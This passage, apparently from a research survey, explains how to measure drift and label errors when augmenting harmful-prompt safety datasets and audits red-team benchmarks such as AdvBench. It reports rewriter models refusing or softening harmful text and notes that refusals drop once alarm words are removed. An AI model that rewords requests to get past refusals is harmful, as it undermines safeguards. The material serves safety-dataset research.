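### Training a classifier to find the augmented prompts

If a classifier can tell augmented prompts from real ones, their distributions differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to test this. The developer takes equal numbers of both kinds, labels each prompt by its source, shuffles them, and sets some aside. The developer then trains a classifier on the rest and compares its accuracy on the prompts set aside with the 50% expected from guessing.

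The accuracy gives a lower limit on the total variation distance. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of the augmented prompts as augmented but also flags 20% of the real ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is 80%. The event "the classifier flags this prompt" has a probability of 0.8 in one distribution and 0.2 in the other, a difference of 0.6. The total variation distance, as the largest such difference, must be at least 0.6. For a balanced accuracy of a, the rule is

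TV ≥ 2a − 1.

Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show that the two sides are equal only for the best possible classifier. A poor classifier can therefore score 50% on two very different sets of prompts. Unequal set sizes can also inflate ordinary accuracy. If 90% of the prompts are augmented, a classifier that always answers "augmented" has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

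A classifier can also score above 50% by chance. When the two distributions are identical, its accuracy on n held-out prompts has a standard error of √(1/(4n)). For 1,000 prompts that is 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 55% is about three standard errors above chance. A smaller test can easily miss the same difference. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would produce a significant result at the 5% level about 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out prompts, but only 41% of the time with 200.

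With enough prompts, almost any difference becomes significant. A score of 50.5% on 100,000 prompts is three standard errors above chance, but it implies a distance of only about 0.01. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, point out that two distributions are seldom exactly equal, so rejecting equality may reveal little. They recommend reporting a lower limit on the distance. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) reports the average and spread of the score over several training runs, because the score varies between runs.

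These error estimates assume that prompts are independent, which versions of the same seed are not. Suppose the 1,000 held-out prompts are 500 real ones and ten versions of each of 50 seeds, and the classifier gets all ten versions of a seed either right or wrong. The augmented half then contains only 50 independent results. The standard error rises to 3.7 points, so a score of 55% is only 1.3 standard errors above chance. All versions of a seed should also go on the same side of the train/test split, or the classifier can recognise the seed from training.

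A classifier may score high for a trivial reason. If every augmented prompt ends with a question mark and only half of the real ones do, the rule "a question mark means augmented" has a balanced accuracy of 75%. That accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.5 between the two sets, even if the prompts ask for the same things. Differences in length can have the same effect. To check for this, the developer can train another classifier on length and punctuation alone. If it does nearly as well as the first, the developer can match the lengths, strip the final punctuation and repeat the full test.

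A model can learn to use even a trivial difference as a shortcut if it is more common in one class, so it is worth running the test separately for harmful and benign prompts.

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, show how sensitive these tests are. They trained small language models to imitate the customers in a telecommunications company's support chats. A classifier that saw only counts of words and short phrases separated whole simulated conversations from real ones with 96–100% accuracy. People, however, had trouble telling the best simulator's conversations from real ones. Typing errors and tone explained little of the classifier's accuracy, which fell by only about 2 points on average after a model translated everything into polite English.

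On single customer messages, the same kind of classifier scored between 61% and 90%, depending on the simulator. Longer texts contain more clues, so scores for one-line prompts and conversations are not comparable. A score near 100% is also weak evidence of severe drift, since it can come from many tiny differences that would not affect a safety system.

### Embedding distances

Maximum mean discrepancy compares average similarities between prompts, where similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity between two real prompts, plus the average between two augmented prompts, minus twice the average between a real prompt and an augmented one. If those averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20. If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the result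 is 0. Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that the units are hard to interpret and that the analyst has to choose the representation in advance.

MAUVE sorts the embeddings of both samples into clusters and compares the share of each sample in each cluster. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure with 500 clusters. One of its measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each sample's cluster shares with the average of the two samples' shares. If the clusters are "casual" and "formal", the divergence is about 0.09 in natural-log units for the earlier paraphraser, which cut the share of casual prompts from 80% to 40%.

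Mehri and colleagues also report two one-sided versions. One rises when simulated users don't do things real users do, and the other rises when they do things real users rarely do. For augmented prompts, the first would correspond roughly to missing variety and the second to unrealistic wording.

A number like 0.09 is hard to judge without a baseline. Mehri and colleagues made one by matching each of 5,000 real coding conversations with a similar conversation by a different user. The divergence between the two sets was 0.028, while the best of 24 simulators scored 0.246. Changing the embedding model or the number of clusters had little effect on the simulators' ranking.

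The choice of text to embed made much more difference. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, then embedded the descriptions. When they embedded the raw conversations instead, every simulator appeared close to real users, which they attribute to shared words and subject matter. This is a serious problem for measuring drift from augmentation, because rewording usually keeps the topic, and an embedding that mainly reflects topic will show little drift however stilted the new prompts sound.

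### Perplexity and ratings of naturalness

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words), it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier tokens)).

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. *Boosting Text Augmentation via Hybrid Instance Filtering Framework* (Yang and Li, 2022) uses a related score as one of its filters and discards augmented texts that score above a threshold.

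A prompt with low perplexity is not necessarily realistic. A polished paraphrase that nobody would type has low perplexity, while the hurried but realistic "ibuprofrn three tiems a day" has high perplexity. A filter that removes only high-perplexity prompts would therefore delete realistic typing errors and keep stilted paraphrases. Average perplexity can also mislead. If real prompts have a perplexity of about 60, a dataset of half polished paraphrases at 20 and half garbled text at 100 has the same average. Comparing the full distribution of values with that of real prompts is better.

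A language model can also rate naturalness directly. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) uses one to score messages from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually the user gives information. To check this scoring, the researchers hid the last user message in about 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and had a strong model reconstruct it. The real messages scored 4.07 on average and the reconstructions 2.94.

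Ratings depend heavily on the criteria used. Veyret and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate single messages for coherence, similarity to the real message and compliance with the assigned role. It rated its own messages highest on all three, but they were the easiest to tell from real ones in the two-sample test. For coherence, it gave real customers' messages 4.30 and its own 4.87. Real people are not especially coherent in support chats, so rating messages on coherence gives realistic ones lower scores.

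### Duplicates

Duplicate counts show how much of an enlarged dataset is repetition. A common measure of word overlap is Jaccard dissimilarity, which *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) uses to compare texts with their paraphrases. It is 1 minus the fraction of the two texts' distinct words that appear in both. "Is it safe to take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day?" has 13 distinct words. Replacing "ibuprofen" with "codeine" leaves 12 shared words out of 14, for a dissimilarity of 0.14. The rewording "Can I take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day without risk?" shares only 9 of 17, for a dissimilarity of 0.47. By this measure, the version that describes an overdose is much closer to the original question than the one that keeps its meaning.

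Developers catch reworded duplicates by comparing embeddings and setting a similarity threshold. One method Inoshita tested requires each new text to have a similarity of no more than 0.90 with existing texts and 0.85 with others in the same batch. Such thresholds are largely a matter of judgement. A threshold that is too strict removes useful variations, and one that is too loose lets through many versions of the same question.

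Vocabulary size is even easier to inflate, because every misspelling counts as a new word. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the two methods that add typing and scanning errors produced the largest vocabularies.

### Label audits

Checking whether inherited labels are still correct requires judging the new prompts themselves. An auditor should use the written safety policy to decide whether each prompt is harmful, without seeing its seed or inherited label, since either could influence the decision. The share of prompts where the auditor's label differs from the inherited one estimates label drift. If the labels differ on 20 of 200 randomly chosen prompts, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

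A random sample can miss the worst subsets. If 2% of the prompts are in Morse code, a sample of 200 will contain about four. A developer can instead audit a fixed number of prompts from each kind of change and weight the results by how common each kind is. The number of versions per seed also matters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Data Augmentation for Emotion Classification in Low-Resource Settings* (2024) checked generated sentences with a separate classifier and found that they kept less of the original emotion as the number of versions per example increased.

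At least two people should judge each prompt, but their raw agreement can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. If 90% of prompts are harmful and two auditors each answer "harmful" 90% of the time at random, they agree on 82% of prompts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the auditors agree on 91% of prompts, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

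Auditors also need some real prompts as a control. In Chalkidis's study, two people identified the intended purpose of 82% of the model-written prompts but only 49% of the real ones, whose labels the author had checked by hand. Some apparent label drift may therefore be ordinary ambiguity.

Because people are slow and expensive, many developers use a language model as the judge. Suppose a share r of labels is false, and the judge rejects a share s of the false labels and a share f of the correct ones. The share it rejects overall is

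o = s·r + f·(1 − r).

If 10% of labels are false, and the judge catches 60% of those but wrongly rejects 2% of the correct labels, the estimated share of false labels is 7.8%. Auditing more prompts will not remove this bias. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is below 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 2.2 points too low.

Solving for r gives a correction:

r = (o − f)/(s − f).

To use this correction, the developer needs estimates of s and f, so people must check some prompts that the judge accepted and some that it rejected. The correction also magnifies random error. In the example it divides by 0.58, so any error in o becomes 1.7 times as large. If the judge rejects false and correct labels at nearly the same rate, the correction is useless.

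A high acceptance rate can mean very little without s, the share of bad paraphrases the judge catches, and f, the share of good ones it wrongly rejects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a language model check their paraphrases, and it accepted 97% as faithful to the original meaning and label. They call the remaining noise negligible, though they acknowledge that the judge may be biased. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of good paraphrases, there may be no bad ones, but if it never rejects a good one and catches only 30% of the bad ones, then 10% of the paraphrases are bad.

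Model judges can also be too strict. Chalkidis's model annotators recovered the intended topic of only 76% of the model-written prompts, compared with 92% for people. If the people were right, the models overstated the error rate threefold (24% instead of 8%) and misjudged at least 17% of the sound prompts. Two human annotators are weak evidence of who was right, but a gap this large shows that relying on models alone is risky.

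A judge that is accurate on plain English may make more errors on dialect or encoded text, so s and f need separate estimates for each kind of change. Using a different model from the one that wrote the prompts is also safer, because a model that does both tasks may misapply the policy in the same way each time. Veyret and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output.

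Some developers replace the judge with a classifier trained on the original data. One of Yang and Li's filters removes any augmented text whose predicted label differs from the label inherited from the original. This can catch a substitution that turns "greatest" into "worst", but it also removes correctly labelled text that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is likely to make these mistakes on unusual prompts, which are often the ones that augmentation was supposed to add.

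## What rewriting experiments show about the prompts

A developer who wants ten rewordings of a prompt can have a language model reword the original ten times, or have it reword the original once and then keep rewording its own output. With the second method, the text soon begins to repeat instead of moving further from the original with every round.

### Repeated paraphrasing settles into cycles

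Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, treated the rewriter as a dynamical system, which is a rule that turns each state into the next. Here the state is a text T, and the rule is a model P that paraphrases it:

Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ).

Such a system can settle at a fixed point, where the text stops changing, or in a cycle of a few texts. The researchers had each of eight models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrase 1,000 human-written English sentences over 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the input to the next round. Four of the models also paraphrased 400 Chinese sentences.

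With every model, each version closely resembled the one two rounds earlier. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini reworded a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. The seventh version had "safeguard" and "dominating", the eighth had "protection" and "overpowering", and the ninth had the first pair again.

To measure this, the researchers used edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their score for M rounds is 1 minus the average distance between versions two rounds apart:

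τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M.

Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone does not prove there is a cycle. The evidence for a cycle is that consecutive versions continued to differ more from each other than versions two rounds apart did.

The model's probabilities suggest why this happens. As the rounds went on, each version became easier to predict from the one before it, and about equally easy to predict in the reverse direction. If A is the most likely paraphrase of B, and B is the most likely paraphrase of A, the chain alternates between them. The same should happen in any task that a model can reverse, and it also happened in polishing and in translating back and forth between English and Chinese. On whole paragraphs, τ was 0.86 for polishing and 0.87 for translation, compared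 with 0.80 for paraphrasing.

Most of the loss of meaning came in the first round of rewriting. After that, similarity to the original, measured with sentence embeddings, held steady or fell slightly, and the models mostly swapped synonyms. Models with stronger cycles kept more of the meaning. Later rounds therefore add little and, by this measure, do little harm.

The cycles were hard to break. The two-round cycle continued when the experiment switched at random among four instructions or four models. It also persisted at higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random, until the output turned into nonsense. An instruction that demanded varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67. When the model also had to avoid the version before last, it went into a three-round cycle.

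The researchers then tried editing 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms barely weakened the cycle (τ fell from 0.77 to 0.73), while swapping words around lowered τ to 0.62. Choosing the least predictable of several candidate rewrites also weakened the cycle but lost some of the meaning. Wang, Li and colleagues recommend choosing a candidate at random, which weakened the cycle and kept more of the meaning. These methods are an awkward fit for a safety dataset, because scrambled word order and loose paraphrases also cause drift.

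### What the cycles imply for ten rewordings per seed

If a chain starts alternating between two wordings after its second round, ten rewordings will contain only four different wordings, two of which appear four times each. A duplicate check has to compare each version with all the earlier ones, because neighbouring versions differ and comparing only those will miss the repeats. Pipelines that return rewritten prompts to the pool for further rewriting, as Moshood and colleagues' did, run the same risk if a language model does the rewriting.

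Rewording the original ten times avoids the cycle, because every version starts from text that a person wrote. The experiment did not test this directly, but the ten candidates in each round became more alike as the rounds went on, so the early rounds offered the most choice. Parallel rewordings can still share a style. Other models' paraphrases became more predictable to Llama-3-8B with each round, which suggests that different models drift towards similar wording. Using three rewriters instead of one may therefore add less variety than a developer expects.

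More variety did help slightly in a small test on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. A classifier trained without augmentation was right 83.1% of the time. Five rounds of paraphrasing raised this to 83.8% when the researchers kept the most predictable candidates and to 84.4% when they kept the least predictable ones. Chance could explain much of these small gains. Also, loose paraphrasing that leaves an article's topic unchanged could easily change a prompt's safety label.

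### Translation there and back

*Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* compares the two main ways of rewording a whole text. It uses GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with emotions. This is not a safety dataset, so the comparison does not test whether a harmful request stays harmful after rewording.

The researchers generated more examples of the five rarest emotions, which had 75 to 291 examples each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 paraphrased the comments under three set-ups. Five translation systems each translated the comments into ten languages and back into English. The table gives the average word difference from the original (Jaccard dissimilarity), the similarity of meaning (cosine similarity of embeddings), and the F1 scores of two classifiers, LaBSE and DistilBERT, on the rare emotions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

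| Method | Word difference | Similarity of meaning | F1, LaBSE | F1, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | – | – | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Five plain copies | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrase, GPT-3.5 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Paraphrase, GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.26–0.31 | 0.21–0.31 |
| Translation, DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Translation, GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
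| Translation, GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Translation, MarianMT | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Translation, GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Good translation systems stayed closer to the original than the paraphrasers did. Two sentences with 13 different words each share about nine words at a dissimilarity of 0.50, but only about four at 0.82. MarianMT, a family of small open translation models, changed as many words as the paraphrasers and lost much more of the meaning. GPT-4-turbo's output barely resembled the original comments, so something probably went wrong. The choice of translation system therefore mattered more than the choice between translating and paraphrasing.

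Training on DeepL's versions gave the best classifier in one case and nearly the best in the other. But only one of the twelve paraphrase results was clearly better than the result from training on five plain copies, and GPT-4-turbo's output did about as well as the copies. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from giving rare emotions more weight in training. With so few examples, some of the differences are probably noise.

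This modestly supports translating safety data through several languages with a good system. Translating repeatedly through the same language is unlikely to add much, because translation cycled so strongly in the earlier experiment.

### Rewriters that refuse or soften

A language model asked to reword a hateful or dangerous text may refuse, or may make the text milder. Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*. They had Llama-2 Chat 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct paraphrase about 30,000 social media posts, of which 26% were hateful. Two annotators then checked 1,000 paraphrases from each model, half of them paraphrases of hateful posts.

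Llama-2 refused to reword the post, or described it instead, in 14% of cases, compared with 11% for Mistral and 5% for Mixtral. If all of these failures involved hateful posts, the failure rates for hateful posts alone would be twice as high.

Softening was a much bigger problem. With every model, almost half of the paraphrases no longer matched their inherited label, mostly because a hateful post had become non-hateful. The annotators counted refusals as non-hateful, so the two sets of figures overlap. Only half of the sample was hateful to begin with, so the rate among hateful posts must have been higher. For example, if 45% of all labels changed and four-fifths of those changes were from hateful to non-hateful, then 72% of the hateful posts became non-hateful.

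The annotators did not relabel a control sample of originals, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement. A few changes also went the other way. For example, one paraphrase made a sarcastic defence of a minority sound sincere and hostile. But disagreement cannot explain the change in vocabulary. Slurs and swear words were among the words most typical of hate in the original posts. In the paraphrases, words such as "individuals", "woman" and "homosexual" replaced the slurs at the top of the list. A classifier trained on these paraphrases could learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate. More than a third of Mixtral's paraphrases also lost all reference to the group the original was about.

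Safety training probably causes some of the softening, but not all of it. Mistral and Mixtral, which do not officially have safeguards, softened the posts only slightly less than Llama-2, which does.

Casula and colleagues filtered the paraphrases by training a classifier on the original posts and discarding every paraphrase whose predicted label differed from the inherited one. The hateful share fell from 26% to between 2% and 4%, so the filter removed roughly nine out of ten paraphrases labelled hateful. Some of these were probably still hateful, because a classifier trained on posts full of slurs can easily miss hatred in polite language. A developer who filters this way may end up with correct labels but hardly any examples of the class that the augmentation was supposed to enlarge.

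The unfiltered paraphrases were nevertheless useful. Classifiers trained on them alone did somewhat worse on the original collection but much better on two others. On a set of tweets labelled for offensive content, the F1 score averaged over both classes rose from 0.51 to about 0.68. The researchers suggest that the paraphrases broke the classifier's reliance on particular keywords. Training on softened posts labelled "hateful" may also make a classifier quicker to flag text, which would help on a test set that defines harm more broadly. In a deployed system, this could increase over-refusal. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) also found that unrealistic text can be useful. Its best results with T5, an older text generator, came from sentences that annotators never judged realistic.

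Repeated rewording makes softening worse. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 rounds from 20 human-written texts with six models. Even when the instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, toxicity scores soon fell close to zero. The researchers fitted a line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

final = I + s · initial.

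If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text's score towards I/(1 − s), and the pull is stronger the closer s is to zero. For example, with I = 0.01 and s = 0.05, a text that starts at 0.90 reaches 0.055 after 50 rounds and about 0.013 after 100. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, reading difficulty or positive tone. Chat training appeared to strengthen the pull in a comparison of two models with and without it.

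These findings do not transfer directly to harmful requests, so the share of labels that turned false for hateful posts shows what can happen but is not an estimate for requests. Toxicity scores measure rude language, and a polite request for help with a poisoning is still harmful. The label becomes false only if the paraphrase changes what the person is asking for. "How can I read my ex's messages without her knowing?" is still a request to invade someone's privacy when it is reworded in formal English, but not when it becomes "How can I communicate better with my ex?" In Moshood and colleagues' hand check, most rewritten harmful requests kept their intent, a much better result than for the hateful posts, although the methods also differed.

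Refusal rates also depend on the subject. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful texts while keeping their meaning. Between 3% and 32% of the answers were refusals or contained unwanted moralising, depending on the model and dataset. Augmentation instead requires a new version that is still harmful, so its refusal rates could well be higher.

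Texts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the data, and texts about gender and sex were 0.81 times as common. An overall refusal rate of 20% would therefore remove about 33% of the texts about nationality and 16% of those about gender and sex. The augmented set would underrepresent some kinds of hate even if every remaining label were correct. Im and colleagues also found fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, so the choice of language can affect which prompts remain.

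Some developers look for a more compliant model. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes a dataset of detoxified hate speech, used GPT-4o mini because it refused less often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini still refused some texts after a second attempt with a different instruction. *ToxiLab* (2024) had open models write hateful examples from scratch, which is a harder test than rewording. At least 85% of the samples from Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B were valid, compared with 10% or less from two Llama models. Gemma-7B refused outright.

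A model can comply with a request for toxic text and still produce unrealistic output. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) altered the internal activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models and had them write toxic versions of neutral sentences. The models used a small, repetitive set of insults. Detoxification models trained on this text scored up to 30% lower than models trained on human data. *PersonaHate* (2026) generates hate speech from the personas of real posters, but still has to filter out refusals. Several judges then label the rest, which is safer than assuming that the intended label is correct.

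### The INSEP pool

A careful filter can discard many reworded prompts, as it did for the training set behind *INSEP*, a method for making refusals harder to remove. The set began with 1,627 harmful seed prompts, mostly from the BeaverTails benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced three paraphrases and three round-trip translations of each seed. A new version was kept only if a Qwen2.5-7B judge rated it equivalent to the original and a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, still marked it unsafe.

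Six versions of each seed would make 9,762 candidates. The final pool of 5,056 prompts contains 3,429 additions to the original seeds, about 35% of those candidates, so each seed gained about two new versions on average instead of six. The totals do not show how many of the missing versions were refusals, softened prompts, poor translations or duplicates.

Checking both meaning and harm is a sensible response to softening, but both filters have the usual weaknesses of model judges and classifiers. The judge and the rewriter were versions of the same model, and Llama Guard discards harmful prompts when it does not recognise their wording.

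The larger pool made almost no difference in a direct comparison on Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers combined resistance to attack, willingness to answer benign requests and general knowledge into one score. With one way of selecting training batches, the larger pool scored 0.700 and the seeds alone scored 0.698; with the other, the scores were 0.689 and 0.694 respectively. A later search over training settings on more models favoured the larger pool, so the rewordings may help in some configurations.

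A pool of 50,050 harmful prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, scored only 0.665 to 0.668 when combined with the same benign prompts, so size alone was not enough. Models trained on this mix resisted attacks slightly better but refused more benign requests.

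## Audits of red-team datasets and human judgements of realism

A rewriting program is limited by its seed prompts, and harmful seed prompts often come from a few public red-team datasets. Researchers have audited several of these datasets for repetition, wording and range of topics. Others have asked professional AI testers what they think of machine-written prompts.

### Near-duplicates

AdvBench has 520 short harmful requests, and the standard part of HarmBench has 200. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) count more than 5,700 papers that cite these two datasets or their main descendants, including SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT took 25 of its 313 prompts directly from AdvBench.

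Golchin and Wetter embedded every prompt and compared all pairs within each dataset. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. They did the same with equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.99, where two prompts are almost exact copies, over 11% of AdvBench was duplicated, rising to over 45% at 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its mathematics sample.

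AdvBench contains more different requests than the 57 suggested by the 11% figure, because each group of duplicates still contributes one. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt per group at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 prompts to 207, while all 200 HarmBench prompts remained. If a model treats every prompt in a group alike, a test on all of AdvBench yields at most 207 independent results, and the true standard error is at least 1.6 times what the usual formula gives for 520 prompts.

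Mathematics problems are a questionable baseline for AdvBench because their writers deliberately vary the people, objects and numbers, while AdvBench consists of one-sentence commands that often open the same way. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should be less affected by shared openings, but a set of short harmless commands would have been a fairer control. The choice of control weakens the comparison at a similarity threshold of 0.85 much more than the count at 0.99.

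They also argue that duplication makes the datasets less "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike everyday prompts. That doesn't follow, because a dataset of 520 copies of one bizarre attack would be as repetitive as possible and still unlike anything ordinary users write.

### Alarm words

Golchin and Wetter also criticise the wording of the prompts. They looked at the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and word triples in the two datasets combined. Many have an openly criminal meaning, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft". Others, such as "without getting caught", use neutral words but signal wrongdoing when they appear in a request. Golchin and Wetter consider these prompts unrealistic because, they argue, real attackers hide their intent and design their requests to get past safety filters. In their tests, models refused far fewer requests once such words were gone.

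That result is good evidence that models react to the words, but not that attackers avoid them. Golchin and Wetter base the claim about attackers on definitions and citations from security research, not on a sample of actual attacks. The claim is also partly true by definition, because if only disguised requests count as attacks, then blunt requests are unrealistic attacks however many people send them. The lists of frequent phrases also don't show what share of the prompts contains one.

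In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) classified the tactics used in six red-team datasets. One of the six consists of harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chats. About 32% of these prompts described the harmful task in softened terms, and 12% implied the harm instead of stating it. In AART, an automatically generated dataset, the shares were 32% and 18%, so by this measure the prompts from real users were no subtler than the generated ones.

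This is weak evidence against Golchin and Wetter, because anyone who collects harmful prompts from chat logs tends to miss the best-disguised ones. Most of the WildChat prompts were also sexual, so their writers may have little in common with skilled attackers. Professional testers seem to watch their wording. One of the 11 in a study described below asked for a feature that would highlight words likely to trigger a safeguard. Blunt prompts are probably a reasonable test of casual misuse, but not of determined attacks.

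### A training set and its benchmarks

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compares its training prompts with its test prompts. The training prompts came from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and the test prompts came from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, which are benchmarks of harmful requests.

Because of its labels, 88% of the training data had to be discarded. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the preferred answer needed to be safe and the rejected one unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because "preferred" only meant the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because "rejected" meant less helpful. The labels fit the original annotators' question but became wrong when the data was reused for another purpose. This is a form of label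 drift that involves no rewording and affects the answers rather than the prompts.

GPT-4o-mini labelled answers as safe or unsafe, and its labels were too lenient. Two of the researchers checked 200 answers that models gave in the later tests. Of the 100 labelled safe, 13 were unsafe, but only 1 of the 100 labelled unsafe was safe. The cleaned dataset therefore probably still contains some unsafe answers as examples of good behaviour.

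GPT-4o-mini also sorted all the prompts into eleven harm categories and one for everything else.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 17.3% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% |
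| Fraud, deception | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| Four smaller categories combined | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Seven categories each make up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they account for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. The total variation distance between the training and test category distributions is about 0.25.

Kumar and colleagues found a much larger difference when they trained a classifier on embeddings to tell training prompts from test prompts. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen training prompt, was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. Guessing gives 0.5, and the AUC was 0.503 when they tried to tell two halves of the training data apart. A second embedding model gave almost the same results.

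An AUC also sets a lower limit on the total variation distance. At any cut-off, the share of test prompts above it can exceed the share of training prompts above it by no more than that distance, which caps the AUC. Rearranging gives

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

The distance is therefore at least about 0.94 for AdvBench, 0.79 for SORRY-Bench and 0.73 for HEx-PHI. A difference of 0.25 in broad topics is unlikely to explain distances this large. The form of the prompts may explain much of the rest. Kumar and colleagues print example training prompts that are questions and AdvBench examples that are commands, and they do not report how well a classifier would do using sentence form or length alone. Near-duplicates may also have helped the classifier. If they split AdvBench at random for cross-validation, many prompts in each held-out part had a close copy in the data it learned from.

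These results show that the second set contains prompts unlike those a model trained on the first set has learned from. Neither set is a sample of production traffic, so the results cannot show which is closer to real use.

### Topics in six red-team datasets

Wu and colleagues' audit includes prompts from real users, taken from WildChat. They sorted the prompts in six datasets, and in TRIDENT-Core, which they generated themselves, into seven categories of harm. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance between each dataset's distribution across these categories and WildChat's.

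| Dataset | Violence | Sexual content | Self-harm | Distance from WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 85.6% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.78 |
| AttaQ | 77.8% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 0.70 |
| SafeRLHF | 66.8% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.70 |
| HH-RLHF | 55.0% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| WildBreak | 22.2% | 3.7% | 6.2% | 0.60 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 27.8% | 13.4% | 8.8% | 0.51 |
| WildChat (harmful prompts) | 8.7% | 55.0% | 2.5% | – |

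Violence is almost ten times as common in AART as in the WildChat prompts, and sexual content is a twelfth as common. The exact figures depend heavily on the categories. None of the seven covers fraud, theft or hacking, so many such prompts were probably counted as violence. Kumar and colleagues' training set, which draws on versions of SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, supports this. Under finer categories, physical harm makes up 12% of it, and hate, harassment and violence together make up 27%. But the skew also appears under a second scheme with eight different categories, where the largest category in AART holds 81% of its prompts and 1.4% of WildChat's.

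WildChat is also an imperfect reference because its users do not represent the users of every product. A developer may weight topics by severity instead of frequency, as *GrandGuard* did.

Wu and colleagues treat an even spread of topics as ideal. They re-sorted the prompts into 100 finer categories and calculated the entropy of each dataset. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally common categories, which gives about 74 for TRIDENT-Core and between 34 and 47 for the other six. WildChat, at 47, is the most even of the six but still far from uniform. Real requests are concentrated on certain topics, so a perfectly even dataset would be unrealistic. Such a dataset may suit training on rare harms, but not estimating how a model will behave in use.

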